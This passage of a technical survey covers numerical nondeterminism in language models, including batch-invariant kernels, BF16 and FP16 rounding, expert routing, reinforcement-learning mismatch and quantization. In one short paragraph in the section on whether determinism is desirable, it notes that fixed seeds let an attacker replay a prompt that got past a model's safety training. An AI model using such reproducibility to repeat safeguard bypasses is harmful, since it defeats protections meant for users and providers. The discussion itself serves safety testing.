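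*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes a kernel that shows this dependence. It sets the number of pieces by dividing a target of up to 528 by eight times the batch size, rounding up, and capping the result at 64. If every request has a long context, a batch of one gives 64 pieces, a batch of eight gives nine, and a batch of 64 gives two. AI agents wrote this kernel, and Bao and colleagues found that 19 of the 83 agent-written kernels they could test broke batch invariance. Developers usually check such kernels for speed and approximate correctness, and neither check catches the problem.

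Batch size affects a model's output only by changing which kernel runs and how that kernel divides the work. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model in BF16 and compared the logits for each text run alone with the logits for the same text in a batch. For texts of 256 tokens, the gap between the top two logits changed at about 54% of steps. For texts of 512 tokens, it never changed at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it changed with batches of 8 and 16 but not with a batch of 32. They found no differences in the same kind of operation on Apple's graphics hardware.

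This may explain why studies disagree about whether large batches cause more variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found more with large ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) held the selection of kernels fixed and found that batches of 8 and 256 agreed on 99.3% of the log-probabilities.

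### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences came later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

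That is strong evidence for the batch explanation, though it covers only one prompt and one model. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a similar comparison on more prompts. Suzuki, who works for a Japanese company that built a system for this kind of assessment, had the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Eight programs sent requests at once, with 70 prompts and five runs of each. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from a quiet server. With it off and everything else unchanged, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", varied on five.

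Variation in commercial services is harder to interpret. Suzuki repeatedly sent the same prompts to 14 deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them gave varying answers. But eight deployments rejected a temperature of 0 and four ignored it, so ordinary random sampling could account for most of the variation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without extra reasoning. Over five runs in a day, its verdict varied on four of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

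### How a rounding error becomes a different text

Yuan and colleagues give the probabilities at a point where two BF16 runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the gap between their logits (at T = 1), so the gap in the first run was

ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125.

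In one run, the gap between the top two candidates was 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. In the other run, the gap was practically zero. This is consistent with a shift of one rounding step, which would have turned a narrow lead into a tie that the software happened to break the other way.

Rounding explains only the first differing token. After that, the runs had different inputs, one ending in "know" and the other in "have", so even exact arithmetic would have continued them differently. Gond and colleagues measured this divergence by running 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but in most texts almost none matched between the first difference and the second. This is partly because the measure compares texts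 position by position, so one extra word shifts everything after it out of line.

Choosing a token can also stop small errors from growing, because a tiny change in the logits doesn't affect the next token's input if the same token is still chosen, though errors can persist in the KV cache. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied models that fed back a continuous output instead of a chosen token. In a test on simple additions in BF16, changing the batch altered 47% of a small model's answers. When the experimenters removed the accumulated rounding differences before every step, the share fell to 0.8%.

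Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often a fork occurs in FP16 by comparing batches of 1 and 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes happened at steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was the case at about 4% of steps. In a separate comparison of formats, the leading token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, the same ratio as between their rounding steps.

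Even these small rates make a change likely in a long answer. If each token has an independent chance q of changing, the chance of at least one change in n tokens is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At the BF16 rate of about 1%, this is 63% for 100 tokens and nearly 100% for 1,000. At the FP16 rate from the same comparison, it is 13% and 75%. These are rough estimates because the rates were measured on existing text, and a model's predictions are often more certain on text it generates itself. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model generate answers to school mathematics problems in BF16, 53.8% of the answers differed between the two batch sizes.

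Fu and colleagues measured how token probabilities, rather than text, varied when they ran each test prompt 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four models and four types of chip. The logits varied by similar amounts across the probability range, but the probabilities varied much more when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9 than when they were near 0 or 1. With only two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the more likely token's probability, p, by about p(1 − p) times that change. A shift of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by about three percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about a tenth of a point. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some are more often uncertain or write longer answers, and suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how easily an answer would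 change.

### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts models have another place where a rounding error can cause a jump. Where an ordinary model has one block of weights that every token passes through, these have many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts and sends each token to the best few. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an example in *RankLane* (2026), has 128 experts in a layer and uses eight per token. The layer's output is

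y = Σ w_e f_e(x), summed over the eight experts with the highest scores,

where f_e is the function that expert e computes and w_e its weight. If the eighth and ninth experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can swap them. Their weights are then almost equal too, but they compute different functions, so the output can change by far more than the original error. This happens inside the network, possibly many layers before any token changes.

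*Variational Routing* (2026) found that very small random disturbances could change which experts a router picked, especially in certain layers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimated how much this matters when a model's weights are stored in fewer bits. The study ran each compressed model both normally and with the original model's routing. Changes in routing accounted for 7–15% of the changed token choices at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits, where the disturbance is smaller. Batching usually disturbs the computation even less, so routing may account for a large share of the token changes it causes, but the study did not test batching. The Feynman test also used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-235B, but Thinking Machines did not measure how much routing contributed.

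Because of routing, the content of other people's prompts matters as well as their number. According to *The qs Inequality* (2026), if the router picks k of E experts for each token, each expert receives an average of Bk/E tokens from a batch of B. With 32 tokens and the Qwen figures above, that average is only two. The actual number depends on where the router sends the other tokens, and it determines the shape of the expert's matrix multiplication.

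Some training systems limit how many tokens an expert may accept and drop the rest. If a server did this while answering users, one person's prompt could cause a token from another's to be dropped, and the second person's answer would change even in exact arithmetic. The batch would then be an input to the model's equations rather than an implementation detail.

### Does accuracy change?

Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The least stable was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. AIME'24 is a set of 30 hard competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 mostly easier ones.

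| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 12 configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of MATH500 accuracy (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500 questions with differing texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average token at which MATH500 texts first differed | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three questions, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Independent changes to individual answers can't produce a larger true standard deviation, but an estimate from 12 runs is imprecise and can exceed that limit. With 500 questions the same formula gives 2.2 points, so the difference between the two tests comes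 mostly from their size. The other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.60 points on AIME'24 in BF16, and the two models that do not reason at length had less than 2.

A difference between two models' scores on a single greedy run of 30 questions may therefore be due to chance. But the table also shows that almost every MATH500 text changed in BF16 while the score hardly did. A configuration can change a particular answer without changing how likely the model is to give each possible answer.

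Yuan and colleagues' tests with random sampling give more direct evidence about the distribution. They ran the same reasoning model 64 times per AIME'24 question at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the scores. Across six configurations, the standard deviation of these averages was 0.37 points in BF16, 0.54 in FP16 and 0.74 in FP32. BF16 had the smallest spread, though it should have had the largest if the configuration shifted a BF16 model's chance of success. On MATH500, with four runs per question, the spread was smaller in FP32 than in BF16 for all four models. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that low precision adds variance to sampled results too. But if the runs used the same random seeds, the FP32 runs may only have repeated more of the same texts.

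Results in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) also suggest that changed answers largely cancel out. The paper compared batch sizes of 1 and 8 on 225 multiple-choice questions. A few answers changed from right to wrong and a few from wrong to right, and the score never moved by more than three questions.

Changing the kernels does slightly change the distribution of outputs. The study of quantization mismatch that held kernels fixed also tested changing them, and found a KL divergence of about 0.2 nats per 768-token text. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. By a standard inequality, someone who knew both distributions perfectly and read one text could correctly guess which set of kernels had produced it at most about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

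The evidence shows that many answers change, but the output distribution changes only slightly and quality doesn't consistently improve or decline. Reading (c), that knowing the hardware doesn't help predict behaviour once the algorithm is known, is false for the exact text of an answer but nearly true for its probabilities. This applies to kernels that work as intended. Faulty kernels at commercial providers have had worse effects.

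### Making determinism cheaper

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem but are slower. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the normal software, 55 with its first deterministic version and 42 after improving the attention kernel. The slowdown varies with the workload. Suzuki's run took only 18% longer with batch invariance, but in the mismatch study, throughput fell to 55% of the normal rate with 32 simultaneous requests. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for this mode in the widely used server program vLLM, still describes it as a beta feature.

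Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server make rounding errors and then corrects those that change which token is chosen. The server first writes a few dozen tokens with the fast kernels. It then feeds these tokens through the model again in a single pass with a fixed shape. Most kernels always add in the same order for a given shape, so this second pass is repeatable. If it predicts the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's choice at that point, and starts writing again from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the second pass, so that rounding errors from the fast kernels cannot affect later tokens. Checking adds little time because the model can process all the tokens in one pass, whereas writing them takes a pass for each token.

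LLM-42's speed advantage over batch-invariant kernels is largest when few users need determinism. In one test, 11 simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second with ordinary kernels. When one of them required a repeatable answer, batch-invariant kernels slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 ran at 911. When every request needed checking, the server rewrote at most 11% of tokens, and usually far fewer.

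Zhao and colleagues avoid checking by processing each prompt alone, then using dummy requests to keep the batch the same size while the model writes its answers. Their system handled 15–324% more work than batch-invariant kernels in the same time. Its guarantee holds only if the type of chip, number format, number of GPUs and software version stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes one of these restrictions with kernels that give identical results on different numbers of GPUs.

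More precise arithmetic makes answers more consistent across configurations, as the FP32 results show, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead changed the model by adding a penalty during training whenever the top two logits were too close. This reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Near-ties became rarer, but those that remained were as sensitive to numerical differences as before.

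### Is determinism desirable?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that making a language model always give the same answer is usually undesirable. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the model is. They report that models which look reliable in one greedy run often fail when the wording of the prompt changes slightly. Some methods also need varied answers. In self-consistency, for example, a model solves a problem several times and takes the most common answer, which is pointless if every attempt is identical. Safety testers need variation too, because a dangerous response that a model gives once in a thousand attempts will probably never appear in a greedy run.

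These are good reasons to sample many answers, but they don't require unpredictable arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that combines deterministic kernels with random sampling. Gond and colleagues explain the method, which adds a random number g(v) to each token's score and picks

argmax_v [z(v)/T + g(v)], with g(v) = −ln(−ln u(v)),

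where the u(v) are numbers between 0 and 1 that a hash function generates from a seed. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. A tester can use 1,000 seeds to get 1,000 samples, find that number 637 is dangerous, and reproduce it exactly for a colleague. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and one of their own goals is that repeated runs should show the same distribution of answers. Fixing the arithmetic makes that easier to achieve.

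Rounding noise is also a poor source of variety. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. Their logits differ by about 2.2, while 99.9% of the BF16 disturbances that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured were at most 0.375. Greedy decoding would therefore almost never choose the less likely token on any server, whereas sampling at T = 1 would choose it one time in ten.

Joshi and colleagues' concern about security is harder to dismiss. Once an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, a deterministic server will give the same harmful answer every time. A provider can prevent this by choosing a new seed for each request. But users who want to reproduce their results need to choose the seed themselves, and an attacker could do the same.

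## Does number precision affect what a network learns?

When a finished model answers a prompt, rounding can change the text but not the weights. During training, rounding also affects the weights. Each step computes a loss, which measures the network's errors, and uses the gradients from backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly. The next step starts from the new weights, so rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps.

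Different rounding always changes the last digits of the weights, but this hardly matters if the resulting networks behave alike. Rounding matters more if it makes a run fail, with learning stopping or the loss exploding, or if the run finishes normally but produces a network that behaves differently. The evidence that rounding can make runs fail is much better than the evidence that it causes lasting differences between finished networks.

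### Small updates and large weights

Training moves weights in very small steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each gradient so that a weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a common learning rate in the later stages of training is 10⁻⁶. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), a report from a company that develops open-source AI software, shows what BF16 does to a small update. Near 1, an update of 0.001 is less than half a BF16 step, so adding it changes nothing:

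1 + 0.001 = 1.001, which becomes 1.

An update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight of 1 disappears in the same way. A million such updates would move the weight to 2 in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it would stay at 1 because the result of each addition rounds back to 1.

Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. They add the updates to this copy and give the network a version rounded to BF16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this standard practice for all language models. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), fine-tuning all the weights of a model that controls robots without this copy loses most of the updates.

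A master copy lets updates accumulate, but the BF16 copy changes only when their total exceeds half a step. If every update to a weight w has the same sign and the learning rate is η, this takes about

K ≈ |w| / (256 η)

steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 1 needs about 3,900 steps and a weight of 0.01 about 39. In a run of 100 steps, the network would therefore keep using the original value of every weight larger than about 0.026.

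Gradients can also round to zero, especially in FP16, whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0. The usual remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant such as 1,024 before backpropagation. By the chain rule, every gradient is then 1,024 times as large, so this one becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. The software divides the gradients by 1,024 before updating the weights. If the constant is so large that a gradient overflows, the software skips that step and tries a smaller constant. BF16 rarely needs loss scaling because it has a wider range.

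### How rounding can stop a network from generalizing

Some small networks memorize their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start getting new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied it mainly in modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers below 113 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In the main experiments, the network trained on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest. Prieto and colleagues investigated why networks trained on so few examples normally grok only with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

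The loss for one example is

L = −log(e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k)) = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} e^(z_k − z_y)),

where z_y is the logit of the correct answer and the last sum covers the wrong answers. Once the network gets every training example right, it can reduce this loss just by multiplying all its logits by a constant. That makes it more confident without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the gradients pointed largely in this direction, so the gap between the correct logit and the others kept growing.

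Eventually the gap becomes so large that rounding removes the wrong answers from the loss calculation. A wrong answer whose logit is 17 lower than the correct one adds e⁻¹⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, to the correct answer's 1, and FP32 rounds the sum to 1. When this happens to all the wrong answers together, the computed loss is exactly 0, and so is the gradient for the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. In FP32 it begins at a gap of about 16. The same calculation gives about 7 for FP16 and 36 for FP64, the 64-bit format.

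On larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise without weight decay, then stopped rising when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in FP64 let accuracy rise for longer and reach a higher level, while FP16 made it stop rising sooner. When the experimenters deliberately set the correct answer's gradient to zero, learning stopped in much the same way, which is good evidence that the missing gradient is the cause.

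With 40% of the pairs, however, even FP64 did not produce grokking. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly,

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0,

so that the terms of the sum stay closer in size. With this change, which they call StableMax, the networks grokked without weight decay. They also tried removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which prevents the network from simply scaling up its logits. A small transformer trained this way on modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorization first.

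The FP64 comparison isolates the effect of rounding better than the StableMax comparison does, because StableMax is a different loss function even in exact arithmetic. Rounding may not be the only obstacle to grokking. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with the ordinary loss and no weight decay.

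Liu and colleagues found that softmax collapse can also destabilize training. The gradient for logit k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the y values each add up to 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradients add up to zero. After collapse, the correct answer's gradient is exactly 0, but the tiny positive gradients for the wrong answers remain. The average of the output layer's weights therefore drifts in one direction. This drift enlarges the features the layer receives, which speeds up the drift, and both grow exponentially.

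Eventually, the gap for some examples falls below the threshold again and their gradients return. By then Adam has adapted to extremely small gradients, so it takes a step about 40 times larger than before, and the network's predictions become almost random. Researchers already called these sudden jumps in the loss slingshots, but usually attributed them to the optimizer. Liu and colleagues eliminated the jumps by computing only the loss in FP64. They also did so without changing the precision, by subtracting the average from the logit gradients so that the gradients added up to zero. This rules out that FP64 helped for some unrelated reason.

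The slingshots may help networks generalize. In a modular division task, test accuracy rose after each one and eventually reached 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that each slingshot pushes the network out of its current solution and gives it a chance to find a better one, though they did not test this directly. Most of these experiments used the whole training set at every step. With ordinary small batches, an image classifier had no visible slingshots, although about half its examples collapsed and its logits still grew quickly.

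### When rounding errors all point the same way

Rounding errors usually do little harm in training because positive and negative errors largely cancel. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) explain a case in which the errors did not cancel. For more than two years, developers had reported that training the small language model GPT-2 in BF16 with flash attention could go well for several thousand steps and then fail, with the loss suddenly exploding. Flash attention is a widely used fast kernel that computes attention in blocks to save memory.

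Qiu and Yao recorded the data from a failed run and replayed it, changing one calculation at a time. The fault lay in the second layer, in the step that adds up the values of earlier tokens. For a token with attention score S_t and value v_t, the kernel computes

Σ_t exp(S_t − m) v_t,

where m is the highest score, and later divides by the total of the weights. Doing only this sum in FP32 was enough to prevent the failure.

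The highest-scoring token has a weight of exp(0) = 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both of their values enter the sum unchanged, as BF16 numbers. The sum of two BF16 numbers of similar size is often exactly halfway between two other BF16 numbers. Normally the computer rounds these halfway sums up about as often as down. But in the affected parts of the network most values were negative, and tiny contributions from other tokens pushed the total just past halfway, so it kept rounding to the more negative number. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399, just below −4.703125, the halfway point between the neighbouring BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, so it rounds to −4.71875.

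Even a consistent bias in the output would matter less if its effects on the weights pointed in different directions. Qiu and Yao found that the error in the gradient of one weight matrix was approximately

α (Σ_T e_T) R,

where α is a constant, e_T is the error that the biased output causes at token T in an intermediate step of backpropagation, and R is a matrix. The sum of the errors was consistently positive, and R was similar for different tokens and training steps. Each step therefore pushed the weights further in the same direction, until the loss exploded.

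To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed m whenever several scores tied for the maximum, so that no weight was exactly 1. Training in BF16 then stayed stable for 600,000 steps. In exact arithmetic the choice of m makes no difference, because it cancels when the kernel divides by the total, so this is unusually direct evidence that rounding caused the failure. The findings held on two Nvidia chips and one from Huawei, so the cause was the number format and the kernel rather than a particular chip. However, Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2, and other failures may have other causes.

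### Training on another program's samples

Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The basic formula for the gradient is

∇J = E_{y∼π}[A(y) ∇log π(y)],

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y and A(y) measures how much better than average that answer scored. The formula assumes that the answers come from π itself, which researchers call on-policy training.

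In practice, one program (the sampler) writes the answers and another (the trainer) computes the gradient, so the sampler's probabilities, μ(y), differ slightly from the trainer's, π(y), even with the same weights. The model therefore learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break.

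The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). An answer that is 1.2 times as likely under the trainer as under the sampler counts 1.2 times as much. For a long answer, this ratio is the product of thousands of token ratios and can become very large, so developers usually cap it or correct each token separately.

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the run without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the mismatch spiked. With importance sampling as the correction, training went smoothly, and the KL divergence between the two programs stayed around 0.001 apart from occasional spikes. The third run used batch-invariant kernels and a modified trainer to make the two programs' probabilities bitwise identical, so the KL divergence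 was exactly 0, and training was smooth without a correction. Each method was run only once, so the experiment cannot show how often the mismatch causes a collapse.

The later diagnostic study compared an ordinary sampler with one that matched its trainer exactly. With the ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, then its reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching sampler, its reward reached 0.534. A smaller model without experts also became unstable when the sampler and trainer differed, and a related training method gave the same result with three random seeds. In the first ten steps of one mismatched run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one training should have produced, compared with none when the sampler and trainer matched.

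Mixture-of-experts models suffer more because the two programs can send a token to different experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio for one token as

π/μ = π + (1 − π) e^ε,

where ε depends on how the logits differ between the programs. Rounding accounted for the many small values of ε, but disagreements about experts greatly increased the number of very large ones. The formula also shows that the same ε changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a nearly certain one. One remedy, which *FP8-RL* (2026) describes, is to record the sampler's choice of experts and reuse it in the trainer.

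### Is FP16 better than BF16 for reinforcement learning?

Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler solution, using FP16 in both programs. FP16's finer steps make differences between kernels matter less. Its narrow range is less of a problem at this stage because earlier training has already determined roughly how large the weights and activations are. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

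The researchers tested the idea on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve in 20–80% of attempts, so a model trained with a good method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only corrected BF16 method that stayed stable reached 95%. In FP16, a basic policy gradient with importance sampling reached 99%.

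Later work has mostly confirmed that FP16 helps, though sometimes only by speeding up learning. With a 4-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) found that FP16 reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The reward became positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that FP16, together with a fix for another rounding problem, stopped a model's outputs from becoming less varied.

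Hugging Face tested several combinations of number formats on a very easy task, in which a small model had to learn to write shorter answers.

| Weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Sampler | Learning rate | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
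| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

Making only the trainer more precise stopped the model from learning. Hugging Face attributes this to clipping, which makes GRPO ignore a token if its probability has changed too much since the sampler produced it. The difference between FP32 and BF16 made some probabilities appear to have changed when the model had not, so training ignored those tokens. A mismatch cannot explain why training also failed when both the trainer and the sampler used BF16. In that case, rounding probably absorbed the updates, since a learning rate ten times as high solved the problem.

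*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) separates these two problems more carefully. Even when the trainer and sampler gave exactly the same log-probabilities, BF16 needed more steps than FP16 to reach the same reward, because small updates to the FP32 master weights often left the BF16 copy unchanged. The mismatch therefore cannot explain all of FP16's advantage. Stochastic rounding addresses this by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. A weight of 1.001 becomes 1.0078 about 13% of the time and 1 otherwise, so the rounded value is correct on average. This made BF16 learn as quickly as FP16. A higher learning rate had the same effect, but moved the model further from its original behaviour.

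*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that precision is the main problem. It argues that noisy gradients make the mismatch grow during training, and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer keeps training stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BF16 for reinforcement learning, arguing that gradients there are irregular and loss scaling often fails. These positions are partly compatible, because a small mismatch might be harmless until an unstable training run amplifies it. In that case, either better precision or a lower learning rate could prevent a collapse.

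### Does rounding leave a different network behind?

Most of these effects stop a run or slow it down, but Qi and colleagues suggest one that could remain in a finished model. Training finds weights that work well with the trainer's arithmetic, but users receive answers from the sampler, and other weights might work better there. Qi and colleagues cite the lower final scores of their stable BF16 runs as evidence. But those runs also learned more slowly, and absorbed updates could account for some of the difference in scores. The nearly equal final rewards in *Relax* suggest that any lasting effect can be small.

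Liu and colleagues found a larger numerical difference in a 110-million-parameter language model. After 100,000 steps, its average logit was 183 when they computed the loss in FP32 and 498 when they used FP64. Higher precision made the logits grow more, the opposite of what happened in their image classifiers. They attribute this to the very uneven frequencies of words, which push the logits up, and say that rounding errors limit this growth. The two networks have different weights, but they could still make the same predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

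An earlier study considered whether rounding explains why many trained transformers seem to have a privileged basis, meaning that the coordinate axes of the residual stream matter more than other directions. The residual stream is the vector that carries information about each token from layer to layer. In principle, its coordinates should have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would not change the function the model computes. Yet the researcher Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large models took values up to 20 times as large as any other.

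In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the cause of the large values in a model with 200 million parameters. They first suspected layer normalization, which treats each coordinate separately, but the large values remained when they replaced it with a version that works the same way however the space is rotated.

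Elhage and colleagues then tested the effect of floating-point precision. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If so, rotating the residual stream should mix them and make the model worse. They rotated a trained model, and its loss hardly changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, although the residual stream no longer had unusually large coordinates. When every layer used the same rotation, the large values reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations.

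Elhage and colleagues concluded that precision was probably not responsible and provisionally blamed Adam. Adam keeps separate statistics for each weight and scales its updates accordingly, so its behaviour depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the parameters, training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and reversing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation, but doing this with Adam gives a different one. Caples and Neuhaus followed this up in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, and Caples reports that a model trained with SGD has no privileged basis. Adam's update rule is part of the training algorithm, so this lasting feature of the weights comes from the training equations rather than from how a computer rounds numbers.

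## What changes when a model's weights are stored in fewer bits?

After training, developers often shrink a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16 but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on many laptops. But 4-bit rounding can turn a small weight into zero, whereas BF16 rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%.

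Quantization is a borderline implementation detail because it changes the weights, which count as part of the algorithm, as well as the number format. However it is classified, developers usually test and explain the original model while many people run a compressed copy, so it matters which facts about the original still hold for the copy.

### Rounding four weights by hand

A simple formula for rounding a weight w to N bits is

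Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here Δ is the step between neighbouring values, and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group that shares the step. For a group with the weights −0.80, 0.34, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.80/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.80/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

| Original weight | w/Δ at 4 bits | Stored integer | Value at 4 bits | Value at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
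| −0.80 | −8 | −8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3375 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11875 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 |

The compressed file stores each weight as an integer number of steps, along with one step size for each group of weights, often 32 or 128 per group. Four bits cover the integers from −8 to 7, so with a step of 0.1, the software would have to store a weight of +0.80 as 0.7 or choose a slightly larger step. Some formats also store an offset for groups that are not centred on zero.

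### Rounding to nearest, GPTQ and AWQ

Rounding to nearest applies this formula to each weight separately. It is fast and needs no data, but it doesn't account for how the errors combine. In the example, the last three weights all round down. If each were multiplied by an input of 1, their sum would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

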